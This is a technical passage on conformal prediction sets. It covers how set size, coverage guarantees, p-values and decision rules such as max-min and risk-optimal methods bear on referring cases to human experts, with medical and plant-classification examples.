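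The effect of producing more singletons depends on the number of labels. With two labels and no empty sets, 95% coverage of 1,000 cases means 50 wrong singletons, however many correct ones there are. A score that produces more singletons therefore reduces referrals without adding unreviewed mistakes. With more labels, some of the 50 misses may be in larger sets, which a person reviews. Shrinking those sets to singletons would remove the chance to correct those misses.

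### Guarantees for the cases nobody reviews

Size-stratified coverage is coverage calculated separately for each set size. When Mehrtens and colleagues measured it on HAM10000, singletons contained the true label more often than the overall target required. They attribute this to the classifier, which tends to be right when it is confident, and note that conformal prediction doesn't guarantee the result.

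A guarantee of 95% coverage among singletons would limit their error rate to 5%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) gives a similar limit on the expected share of misses among the sets that an analyst finds informative. In a medical example, these are the prediction sets for patients who get no further examination. A set that contains every label can't miss, so any misses occur in the remaining sets and make their coverage lower than the overall figure.

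Another way, called selective classification, is to control the error among accepted answers directly. The system accepts the most probable label only if its probability is above a threshold set using labelled examples. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines this with prediction sets, using one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to decide how many labels an accepted case receives.

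A lower error rate usually costs more referrals. In this invented example, a hospital ranks its 800 singletons by the classifier's confidence and accepts only the most confident ones:

| Cases accepted | Wrong among them | Error among accepted cases | Cases referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 50 | 6.25% | 200 |
| 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 300 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |

Cutting the error rate from 6.25% to 1% takes 300 more referrals. If the wrong singletons had the same confidence scores as the right ones, raising the threshold would add referrals without lowering the error rate.

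The guarantee also requires enough labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold gives an error rate below 5%, a hospital needs at least 59 accepted calibration cases without a mistake. For a rate below 1%, it needs 299. Mehrtens and colleagues found that rejecting more images eventually lowered the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few accepted images remained to estimate it. On tissue images, 10,000 calibration examples supported higher guarantees than 1,000.

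Such a guarantee can allow a higher error rate among answered requests than the stated risk. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares conformal sets with selective prediction on MASSIVE, a dataset of user requests that a program must sort by purpose. Conformal sets with 90.4% coverage averaged 1.67 labels, while selective prediction gave single answers to 94.0% of requests, with risk guaranteed to be at most 6.3%. The paper defines risk as the share of all requests that are both answered and wrong, so the limit among answered requests is 6.3/94.0, or 6.7%. A system that answered only 10% of requests could meet the same guarantee with 63% of its answers wrong.

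Limiting the error rate for each true class, as Kalan and colleagues do, doesn't control the error rate among accepted answers either. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are high-risk and the limit is 10% for each class. The system may then label 95 of the 950 healthy patients high-risk. Even if it also labels 45 high-risk patients correctly, 68% of the patients labelled high-risk are healthy. The limit does ensure that the system misses at most five high-risk patients, which may matter more to the hospital.

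### Mistakes that raise no alarm

The singleton rule can't catch a mistake when the classifier confidently confuses two classes. Suppose it assigns a photograph of a melanoma probabilities of 0.97 for mole and 0.02 for melanoma. The set is {mole}, so no doctor sees the case. The language models made similar mistakes with look-alike puzzle pieces. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on HAM10000, coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. Choosing an expert by segregativity can't help with {mole}, since the system picks an expert only for cases it defers.

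The rule can also fail on inputs unlike the calibration data. Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others, where coverage fell below the target. Coverage also fell when they kept the original clinics but changed how common each class was, which could happen if a hospital began to see more patients with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage, but a hospital has to notice the change before it can collect and label such images. Set size may not reveal the change, because a classifier can be confident about kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

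A hospital can look for both kinds of mistake by having doctors review a random sample of singletons. If 6.25% of the 800 singletons are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one mistake about 96% of the time. Rare mistakes need a larger sample. If only 1 in 200 singletons is a melanoma, a sample of 50 will usually contain none.

### An empty set can call for opposite responses

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a classifier not to answer. When there are two possible labels, a set containing both is an ambiguity rejection, because the classifier can't tell which one is right. An empty set is a novelty rejection, because neither label fits the input well enough. A second opinion may settle an ambiguous case, but a novel one may need a new photograph or a label that isn't on the list.

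But empty sets also have the other causes described earlier, so the right response depends on the score that produced the set. Bary and colleagues treat an empty LAC set as a sign of ambiguity and send the case to the expert with the highest overall accuracy. With the randomised versions of APS and RAPS, they instead accept the classifier's answer, because the random draw can leave out the top label even when the classifier is almost certain of it.

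A system also needs an explicit rule for empty sets. KnowNo asks for help unless the set has exactly one option, so an empty set leads to a request. Ivanova and colleagues count a request only when the set has more than one option, so an empty set does not count. The image search returns any set of at most five images, including an empty one.

### How close the other labels came

A set at one error level shows which labels passed the threshold, but not how close the others came. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, by Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), uses the conformal p-value of every label to recover this information. For an input x and a label y, the p-value is

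p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 calibration examples have scores at least as high as the malamute label's, that label's p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. A label enters the prediction set when its p-value is above the error level. These p-values are not class probabilities and don't have to add up to 1.

Two older measures summarise the p-values. Conformal unconfidence is the second-largest p-value, and fuzziness is the sum of all p-values except the largest. The table shows four invented photographs.

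| Photograph | Husky | Malamute | Wolf | Tabby cat | Set at error level 0.05 | Unconfidence | Fuzziness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | {husky} | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | {husky} | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | {husky} | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | {} | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The first three photographs have the same set, but malamute was closer to being included for A than for B. At an error level of 0.03, A's set would be {husky, malamute} and B's would still be {husky}. Fuzziness can separate A from C because C has three close rivals, but unconfidence can't because it depends only on the closest rival.

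Unconfidence and fuzziness both ignore the largest p-value, called credibility, so neither separates B from D. Credibility is 0.80 for B but only 0.03 for D, which no label fits well. An overseer who relied on either measure would also need to see credibility, or they would miss the empty set's warning.

The singleton rule is a threshold on unconfidence, the second-largest p-value, because a set has two or more labels exactly when that p-value is above the error level. Changing the error level therefore moves the cut-off but doesn't change the order in which the rule refers cases, as long as the rule treats empty sets like singletons.

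### From p-values to a family of probabilities

Chau and colleagues connect these measures to credal sets. A credal set is a family of probability distributions that satisfy stated limits. They first raise the largest p-value to 1. The probability of any group of labels can then be at most the largest p-value in the group. For photograph A, the probability that the animal isn't a husky can be at most 0.04, so the probability of husky lies between 0.96 and 1. The width of this range, 0.04, is the unconfidence. The range describes the family of distributions and doesn't guarantee that husky is right for this photograph.

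Another credal measure, generalised Hartley, averages the logarithm of set size over all error levels from 0 to 1. For photograph A, the set has two labels for error levels from 0.02 to 0.04, three from 0.01 to 0.02 and four below 0.01. The measure is therefore

0.02 × log₂ 2 + 0.01 × log₂ 3 + 0.01 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.056 bits

Generalised Hartley is 0.020 bits for B and 0.080 bits for C. It counts all the rival classes but gives less weight to those ranked lower, while fuzziness weights them all equally and unconfidence counts only the closest.

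### Do p-values choose better cases to refer?

Chau and colleagues tested how well each measure selects cases to reject. They removed the most uncertain images first and averaged the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 90%. The table shows some of the results with LAC. The last row gives the best result among three error levels for each dataset.

| Measure of uncertainty | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
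|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 87.3% | 97.8% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| Fuzziness | 86.4% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| Unconfidence | 86.3% | 97.7% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| One minus the top probability | 87.3% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Set size | 86.1% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 87.1% |

Generalised Hartley beat set size on all four datasets, by 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points. The two older measures did worse than set size on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so using every p-value helps only if the measure weights the competing classes well.

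The classifier's top probability needs no calibration, yet it matched generalised Hartley on CIFAR-100 and did slightly better on Tiny ImageNet. It also beat unconfidence on three of the four datasets, which is evidence against using the singleton rule to choose referrals. With the APS, RAPS and SAPS scores, the top probability beat all five credal measures in every test of this kind. The p-values come from the classifier's probabilities and contain no separate evidence about the image, which makes this result less surprising.

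Chau and colleagues also tested whether the measures could detect images unlike the calibration data. They calibrated a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary images and calculated how often an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary one, where 50% is chance. For CIFAR-100 images, which show other categories, generalised Hartley reached 86.2% and the top probability reached 85.5%. Set size reached 82.8% at an error level of 0.01, but only 53.9% at 0.05.

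At 0.10, set size scored 50% on all four main comparisons because every image had a set of one label. Chau and colleagues had replaced empty sets with singletons, so the score leaves out any warning from the empty sets. Still, a team that used these sets to decide on referrals would have sent no unfamiliar images to a person.

The credal measures had only a small advantage over plain probabilities in these tests. With LAC, generalised Hartley beat the top probability on all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. With APS and RAPS, some credal measures did better on four of six comparisons, and with SAPS none did. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten categories, every measure scored about 60% or less. So if a hospital's new scanner changed its images only slightly, the hospital could miss the change with any of these measures.

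## What does set size leave out of a decision?

Referral rules based on set size treat a case as harder when its prediction set is larger. But a doctor often has to choose an action, and several labels may call for the same one. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin marks into mole, freckle, benign keratosis (a harmless growth) and melanoma. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that leaving a mark alone has a penalty of 0 if it is benign and 100 if it is melanoma, while a biopsy always has a penalty of 1.

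| Prediction set | Highest cost of leaving the mark alone | Highest cost of a biopsy | Action with the better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| {mole, freckle, benign keratosis} | 0 | 1 | Leave it alone |
| {mole, melanoma} | 100 | 1 | Biopsy |

The set with three labels gives the easier decision. All three labels are benign, so if the set contains the true one, the doctor can leave the mark alone without knowing which it is. The set with two labels calls for a biopsy, but a hospital that reviewed the largest sets first would review it after the set with three.

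### A set doesn't rank its labels

With these costs, a biopsy is worthwhile on average if the probability of melanoma is above 1%. The set {mole, melanoma} doesn't show whether that probability is 0.3% or 60%. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a user who wants the lowest average cost has no single best way to use a prediction set. The user has to add beliefs of their own, and the right action depends on those beliefs.

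Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies, and we can apply four of them to the skin marks. Suppose 70% of all marks are moles, 0.5% are melanomas, and the error level is 5%. In the hospital's records, 0.2% of past cases with the three benign labels were melanomas, compared with 10% of past cases with the pair.

| How the user forms a belief | Melanoma, given the three benign labels | Melanoma, given {mole, melanoma} |
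|---|---|---|
| Ignores the set | 0.5%: leave alone | 0.5%: leave alone |
| Knows the record for each set | 0.2%: leave alone | 10%: biopsy |
| Divides belief equally within the set | 0%: leave alone | 50%: biopsy |
| Uses the set to check prior expectations | 5%: biopsy | 0.7%: leave alone |

The user in the last row assigns 95% probability to the labels in the set and 5% to the labels outside it, then divides each share among its labels in proportion to how common they are. Melanoma is the only label missing from the benign set, so it gets the full 5%. In the pair, melanoma shares the 95% with moles, which are 140 times as common, so it gets only 0.7%.

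This user orders biopsies for the benign set but not for the riskier marks. According to the records, they would do better to ignore the sets. Their mistake is applying the 95% average to each individual set, the misreading described in the first section. Hullman and colleagues also note that such strategies can do better or worse than using no set, depending on the setting.

Someone who already knows how likely each diagnosis is for a given photograph learns nothing from the set. Other users may consider similar labels that aren't in the set, such as melanoma when the set contains "mole". Set size still matters to a user with little time, because each additional label takes effort to check.

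Hullman and colleagues also cite interviews in which clinicians wanted to use prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses depend on which conditions are in the set, regardless of its size.

Calibrated probabilities are easier to act on than a prediction set alone. If a classifier is calibrated, the event occurs in 3% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 3%. Suppose a clinic counts a missed melanoma as a loss of 100 and a biopsy as a loss of 1. A doctor there who sees a 3% probability of melanoma can compare an expected loss of 3 from leaving the mark alone with a loss of 1 from a biopsy, and choose the biopsy. A clinic that counts a biopsy as a loss of 5 can use the same probability and decide to leave the mark alone. The prediction set alone doesn't give doctors the probability they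 need for this comparison.

Calibration has limits too. If the patient says the mark has doubled in size within a month, a probability based only on the photograph is no longer right for that patient. Hullman and colleagues show that relying on the model's probability can then be worse than using the doctor's own information. The best signal would combine the model's probability with the doctor's information. Calibration is also hard to achieve with many labels, because the data it requires can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

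### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A user who wants protection against bad outcomes has a clearer way to use a set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, analyse the max-min rule, which chooses the action with the best worst outcome over the labels in the set:

a*(C) = arg max over actions a of [min over labels y in C of u(a, y)]

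Here u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the true label is y, and higher is better. In the skin example, utility is the negative of the cost. Whenever the set contains the true label, the chosen action's utility is at least as high as its lowest utility across the labels in the set. With 95% coverage, this lower bound holds in at least 95% of cases.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for a cautious user who knows only the sets and their coverage. This user wants the highest average minimum utility that holds with the chosen probability. For any error level below 50%, no other rule guarantees more under the least favourable data consistent with that coverage.

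Their experiment with chest X-rays shows why the labels matter more than their number. They assigned these utilities, with some help from AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Additional testing is the best choice for both {pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity} and {normal, pneumonia}. Its utility is at least 7 for the first set but can be as low as 4 for the second. The larger set gives a better guarantee because testing is useful for all three of its conditions.

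Kiyani and colleagues prove that this cautious user loses no guaranteed utility by following the max-min rule with a well-chosen set, even though the rule ignores the probabilities of the labels within the set. Suppose someone who knows all the probabilities chooses an action and promises a minimum utility for each patient, and 95% of these promises hold. For each patient, let the set contain every label for which the action would keep the promise. These sets contain the true label in 95% of cases, and applying the max-min rule to them guarantees at least the promised utility in those cases. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives a matching result for a single case with known probabilities.

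### Building sets around the action

The proof suggests how to construct sets for a decision. Suppose we want 97% coverage for a skin photograph with probabilities of 0.60 for mole, 0.25 for freckle, 0.12 for benign keratosis and 0.03 for melanoma.

1. For each action, we find the lowest cost limit that holds with 97% probability. The limit is 0 for leaving the mark alone and 1 for a biopsy.
2. We choose the action with the lower limit, which is to leave the mark alone.
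3. We include every label for which this action stays within its limit. The set is {mole, freckle, benign keratosis}.

At 99% coverage, the limit on the loss from leaving the mark alone is 100, so we choose the biopsy. A biopsy has a loss of 1 for each of the four labels, so the set contains all of them. The decision is settled even though the set is as large as it can be.

Coverage can vary from patient to patient as long as the average is high enough. For each input, the method chooses the coverage t that maximises guaranteed utility plus β × t, where β is a reward for coverage, set to the same value for every patient. For the photograph above, going from 97% to full coverage lowers guaranteed utility by 1 and adds 0.03β, so it is worthwhile once β is above about 33. For a photograph with a 20% probability of melanoma, full coverage is worthwhile once β is above 5, so the riskier patient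 gets a biopsy first as β rises.

Risk-Averse Calibration, or RAC, chooses β using labelled calibration examples. For a new photograph, it treats each possible label in turn as the true one. It finds the smallest β at which the sets cover enough of the examples, counting the new photograph as one of them, and keeps the label if the photograph's set at that β contains it. This preserves the average coverage guarantee.

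Average coverage can meet the target while some patients still face a serious risk. If half the patients have a 3% probability of melanoma and half have a 20% probability, leaving every mark alone gives 88.5% coverage. At an error level of 12%, the method would recommend leaving every mark alone, because the guaranteed loss is 0. At 5%, it would recommend biopsies for the second group.

In the X-ray experiment, Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with the max-min rule applied to LAC sets, APS sets and a third kind of set designed for decisions. Of these methods, RAC guaranteed the highest average utility at every error level and had the highest actual average utility. A rule that maximised expected utility using calibrated probabilities had a higher average utility than all of them, but it chose no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC chose no action for under 10% of these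 patients at an error level of 2%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

This improvement would probably be smaller with a classifier that recognised COVID-19 more often, because RAC would have less to correct. With these utilities, taking no action can have a higher expected utility than testing only if the probability of a normal X-ray is above about 54%. The calibrated probabilities must therefore have favoured "normal" for most of the patients with COVID-19.

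A second experiment used film ratings from MovieLens. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. The max-min rule recommends a film with the set {4, 5} but not one with the singleton {2}, so the larger set leads to the more confident action. At an error level of 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than maximising expected utility did, but its average utility was 15% lower.

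### The cost of labels outside the set

The max-min rule ignores what happens when the set misses the true label. That suits a user who cares only about a minimum that holds 95% of the time, but the remaining 5% may include the most expensive mistakes. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise the highest expected cost that the coverage allows. For an action a and a set S, it is

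L(a) = ℓ_in(a) + α × max(0, ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a))

The action's largest loss is ℓ_in over the labels inside the set and ℓ_out over those outside. The formula follows from imagining an opponent who chooses the true label and must pick from the set with probability at least 1 − α. The opponent picks the label with the largest loss inside the set, but if a label outside has a larger loss, the opponent picks that one with probability α.

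This reverses the advice for the three benign skin labels. At an error level of 10%, leaving the mark alone can have an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 1 for a biopsy. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy, as for {mole, melanoma}. Leaving the mark alone would be the better choice only if the error level were below 1%.

The formula assumes that coverage holds for each input, but Wang and Dobriban apply it to sets that guarantee coverage only on average. The calculated limit of 10 might therefore be too low for a particular patient. In the earlier example, a patient with a 20% probability of melanoma had an expected cost of 20 without a biopsy, twice that limit.

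Wang and Dobriban also build sets that suit this rule, using Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP). They repeated the X-ray experiment with the original utilities converted to costs. ROCP and RAC had similar worst-case costs. ROCP's actual average cost was slightly higher than RAC's, but it chose the worst action for a sick patient less often.

Multiplying the costs of serious mistakes by ten made the difference between RAC and ROCP much larger. RAC's costs rose sharply at higher error levels, while ROCP almost eliminated the worst mistakes. Changing only the decision rule, from max-min to Wang and Dobriban's, also lowered average costs at error levels of 5% and above with LAC, APS or singleton-optimised sets.

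The loss table helps explain why ROCP was so safe. The loss from additional testing is never more than 6, while the loss from taking no action can be 100. Even when the prediction set is {normal}, taking no action has a worst-case expected loss of 100α, where α is the error level. This is above 6 once α is above 6%, and from that point the rule recommends testing for every patient with a non-empty set. This may be sensible with such losses, but the contents of the set no longer affect the decision.

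Average coverage also allows most misses to fall on patients who receive one action, such as being sent home. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) therefore seeks a separate guarantee for each action. This can require larger sets or a cautious default action for patients near the boundary between two choices.

The methods described so far assume that the action doesn't change the true label, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a patient's recovery after treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses a separate set of possible outcomes for each action and studies which kind of coverage justifies the max-min rule. One patient can then have a small set for surgery and a large one for a drug, so no single set size describes the case.

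### When guarding against the worst case backfires

The max-min rule doesn't account for how likely each label in the set is. If the set is {mole, melanoma} and the probability of melanoma is 0.3%, the rule still leads to a biopsy, which has a loss of 1, to avoid an expected loss of 0.3. Larger sets can make this worse because they are more likely to contain an improbable label with a bad outcome.

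*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) tested the rule on two tasks on which even experts often disagree. In the first, a language model wrote replies to students who had made a mathematical mistake. A tutor can use different strategies, such as asking a guiding question or giving away the solution. A smaller model estimated the probability of each strategy, and conformal prediction at an error level of 5% turned these probabilities into sets of strategies.

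The tutoring model wrote 32 candidate replies for each case, and another language model judged how well each reply suited each strategy. The max-min rule chose the reply with the highest score for its worst strategy in the set. The Bayes rule chose the reply with the highest average score, weighted by the probabilities of the strategies. A separate reward model, trained to judge tutoring, then evaluated the chosen replies:

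| Method | Average reward | Preferred to an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply, taken at random | 0.858 | – |
| Bayes rule, all strategies | 0.892 | 54.3% |
| Bayes rule, strategies in the set | 0.892 | 54.3% |
| Max-min rule | 0.809 | 39.3% |

The sets contained 77% of all strategies on average. More than half the time, they included giving a generic answer and giving away the solution, which are often poor teaching. Replies tended to score worst for these strategies, so max-min chose replies that suited them. The harm came from judging each reply by its worst score across the set, not from using the set itself, since the Bayes rule did equally well with the set and the full list.

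In the second task, three language models wrote peer reviews of research papers, and the uncertain label was the paper's score. Max-min usually improved on an ordinary review, though the Bayes rule generally did better. For Qwen3's reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, max-min was best on three of four quality measures. On another dataset, it lowered the actionability score of Qwen3's reviews from 1.48 to 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 4.

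Daheim and Gurevych suggest that wide sets can weaken the max-min rule. The tutoring result fits this explanation, but the reviewing results are mixed. The dataset on which Qwen3's reviews became less actionable had narrower sets than the ICLR papers (47% of the possible scores, compared with 64%). The effect seems to depend on which labels are in the set and how the judge scores them, as well as on the set's width. The evidence comes from models judging text, so it doesn't show whether real students learned more or less.

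When one model produced between 16 and 192 candidate reviews for each ICLR paper, max-min tended to choose worse reviews as the number of candidates grew, while the Bayes rule chose better ones.

### Rare labels behind good averages

These rules can't respond to melanoma by name if the prediction sets regularly leave it out. Average coverage and average set size can still look good, because melanoma is rare. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found the same problem with rare species in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with thousands of pictures of some species but only a handful of others.

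Ordinary LAC sets with a 90% coverage target averaged only 1.57 labels across the 1,081 species. Yet for 421 species, the set contained the right name in at most half of the test photographs. This count is rough because most species have fewer than ten test photographs, but Ding and colleagues found similar overall patterns in a smaller version of the dataset with 100 test photographs per species.

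A separate threshold for each species solved the coverage problem, but the average set then had 780 labels. This is because the calibration formula from the first section requires at least nine calibration photographs of a species to give it a finite threshold at an error level of 10%. A species with fewer photographs has to be included in every set to guarantee 90% coverage.

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The first divides the classifier's probability for a species by how common the species is:

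s(x, y) = −p(y | x) / p(y)

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.60 for a species that makes up 5% of all photographs, and 0.01 for one that makes up 0.01%. Dividing each probability by the species' share of photographs gives 12 and 100, so a rule that ranks species by this ratio adds the rare species to the set first. The rule counts every species equally, so if the probabilities are correct, it gives the highest average coverage across species of any method with the same average set size. With this rule, average set size on Pl@ntNet-300K rose from 1.57 to 2.57, and the number of species with coverage of at most 50% fell from 421 to 180.

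A user can also give some species more weight. When Ding and colleagues did this for 33 at-risk species, coverage of those species improved, the sets became slightly larger, and coverage of the other species didn't noticeably change. A hospital could give melanoma more weight in the same way.

The second compromise mixes the common threshold with the separate threshold for each species. With 99% of the weight on the separate thresholds, the sets averaged 7.6 labels instead of 780. The proven coverage drops from 90% to 80%, though the coverage measured in the experiments stayed close to 90%.

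To see how these sets might affect decisions, Ding and colleagues simulated two people, an expert verifier and a random guesser, as well as mixtures of the two. The expert verifier always finds the right species if it is in the set, so their accuracy for a species equals the coverage for that species. The random guesser picks a label from the set uniformly at random, as in discounted accuracy, so a set of 780 labels is almost useless to them.

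The sets with separate thresholds worked well only when the simulated person acted mostly like the expert verifier. Ordinary LAC sets and the sets adjusted for rarity worked well for every mixture of behaviors. The adjusted sets also made accuracy more even across species, with higher accuracy for the species that people got wrong most often and slightly lower accuracy for the easiest ones.

Neither simulated person has more trouble with look-alikes than with other plants, because the verifier can tell every pair apart and the guesser confuses all pairs equally. Ding and colleagues also point out that their accuracy measure leaves out the effort of searching a long set, which even an expert would need to do.
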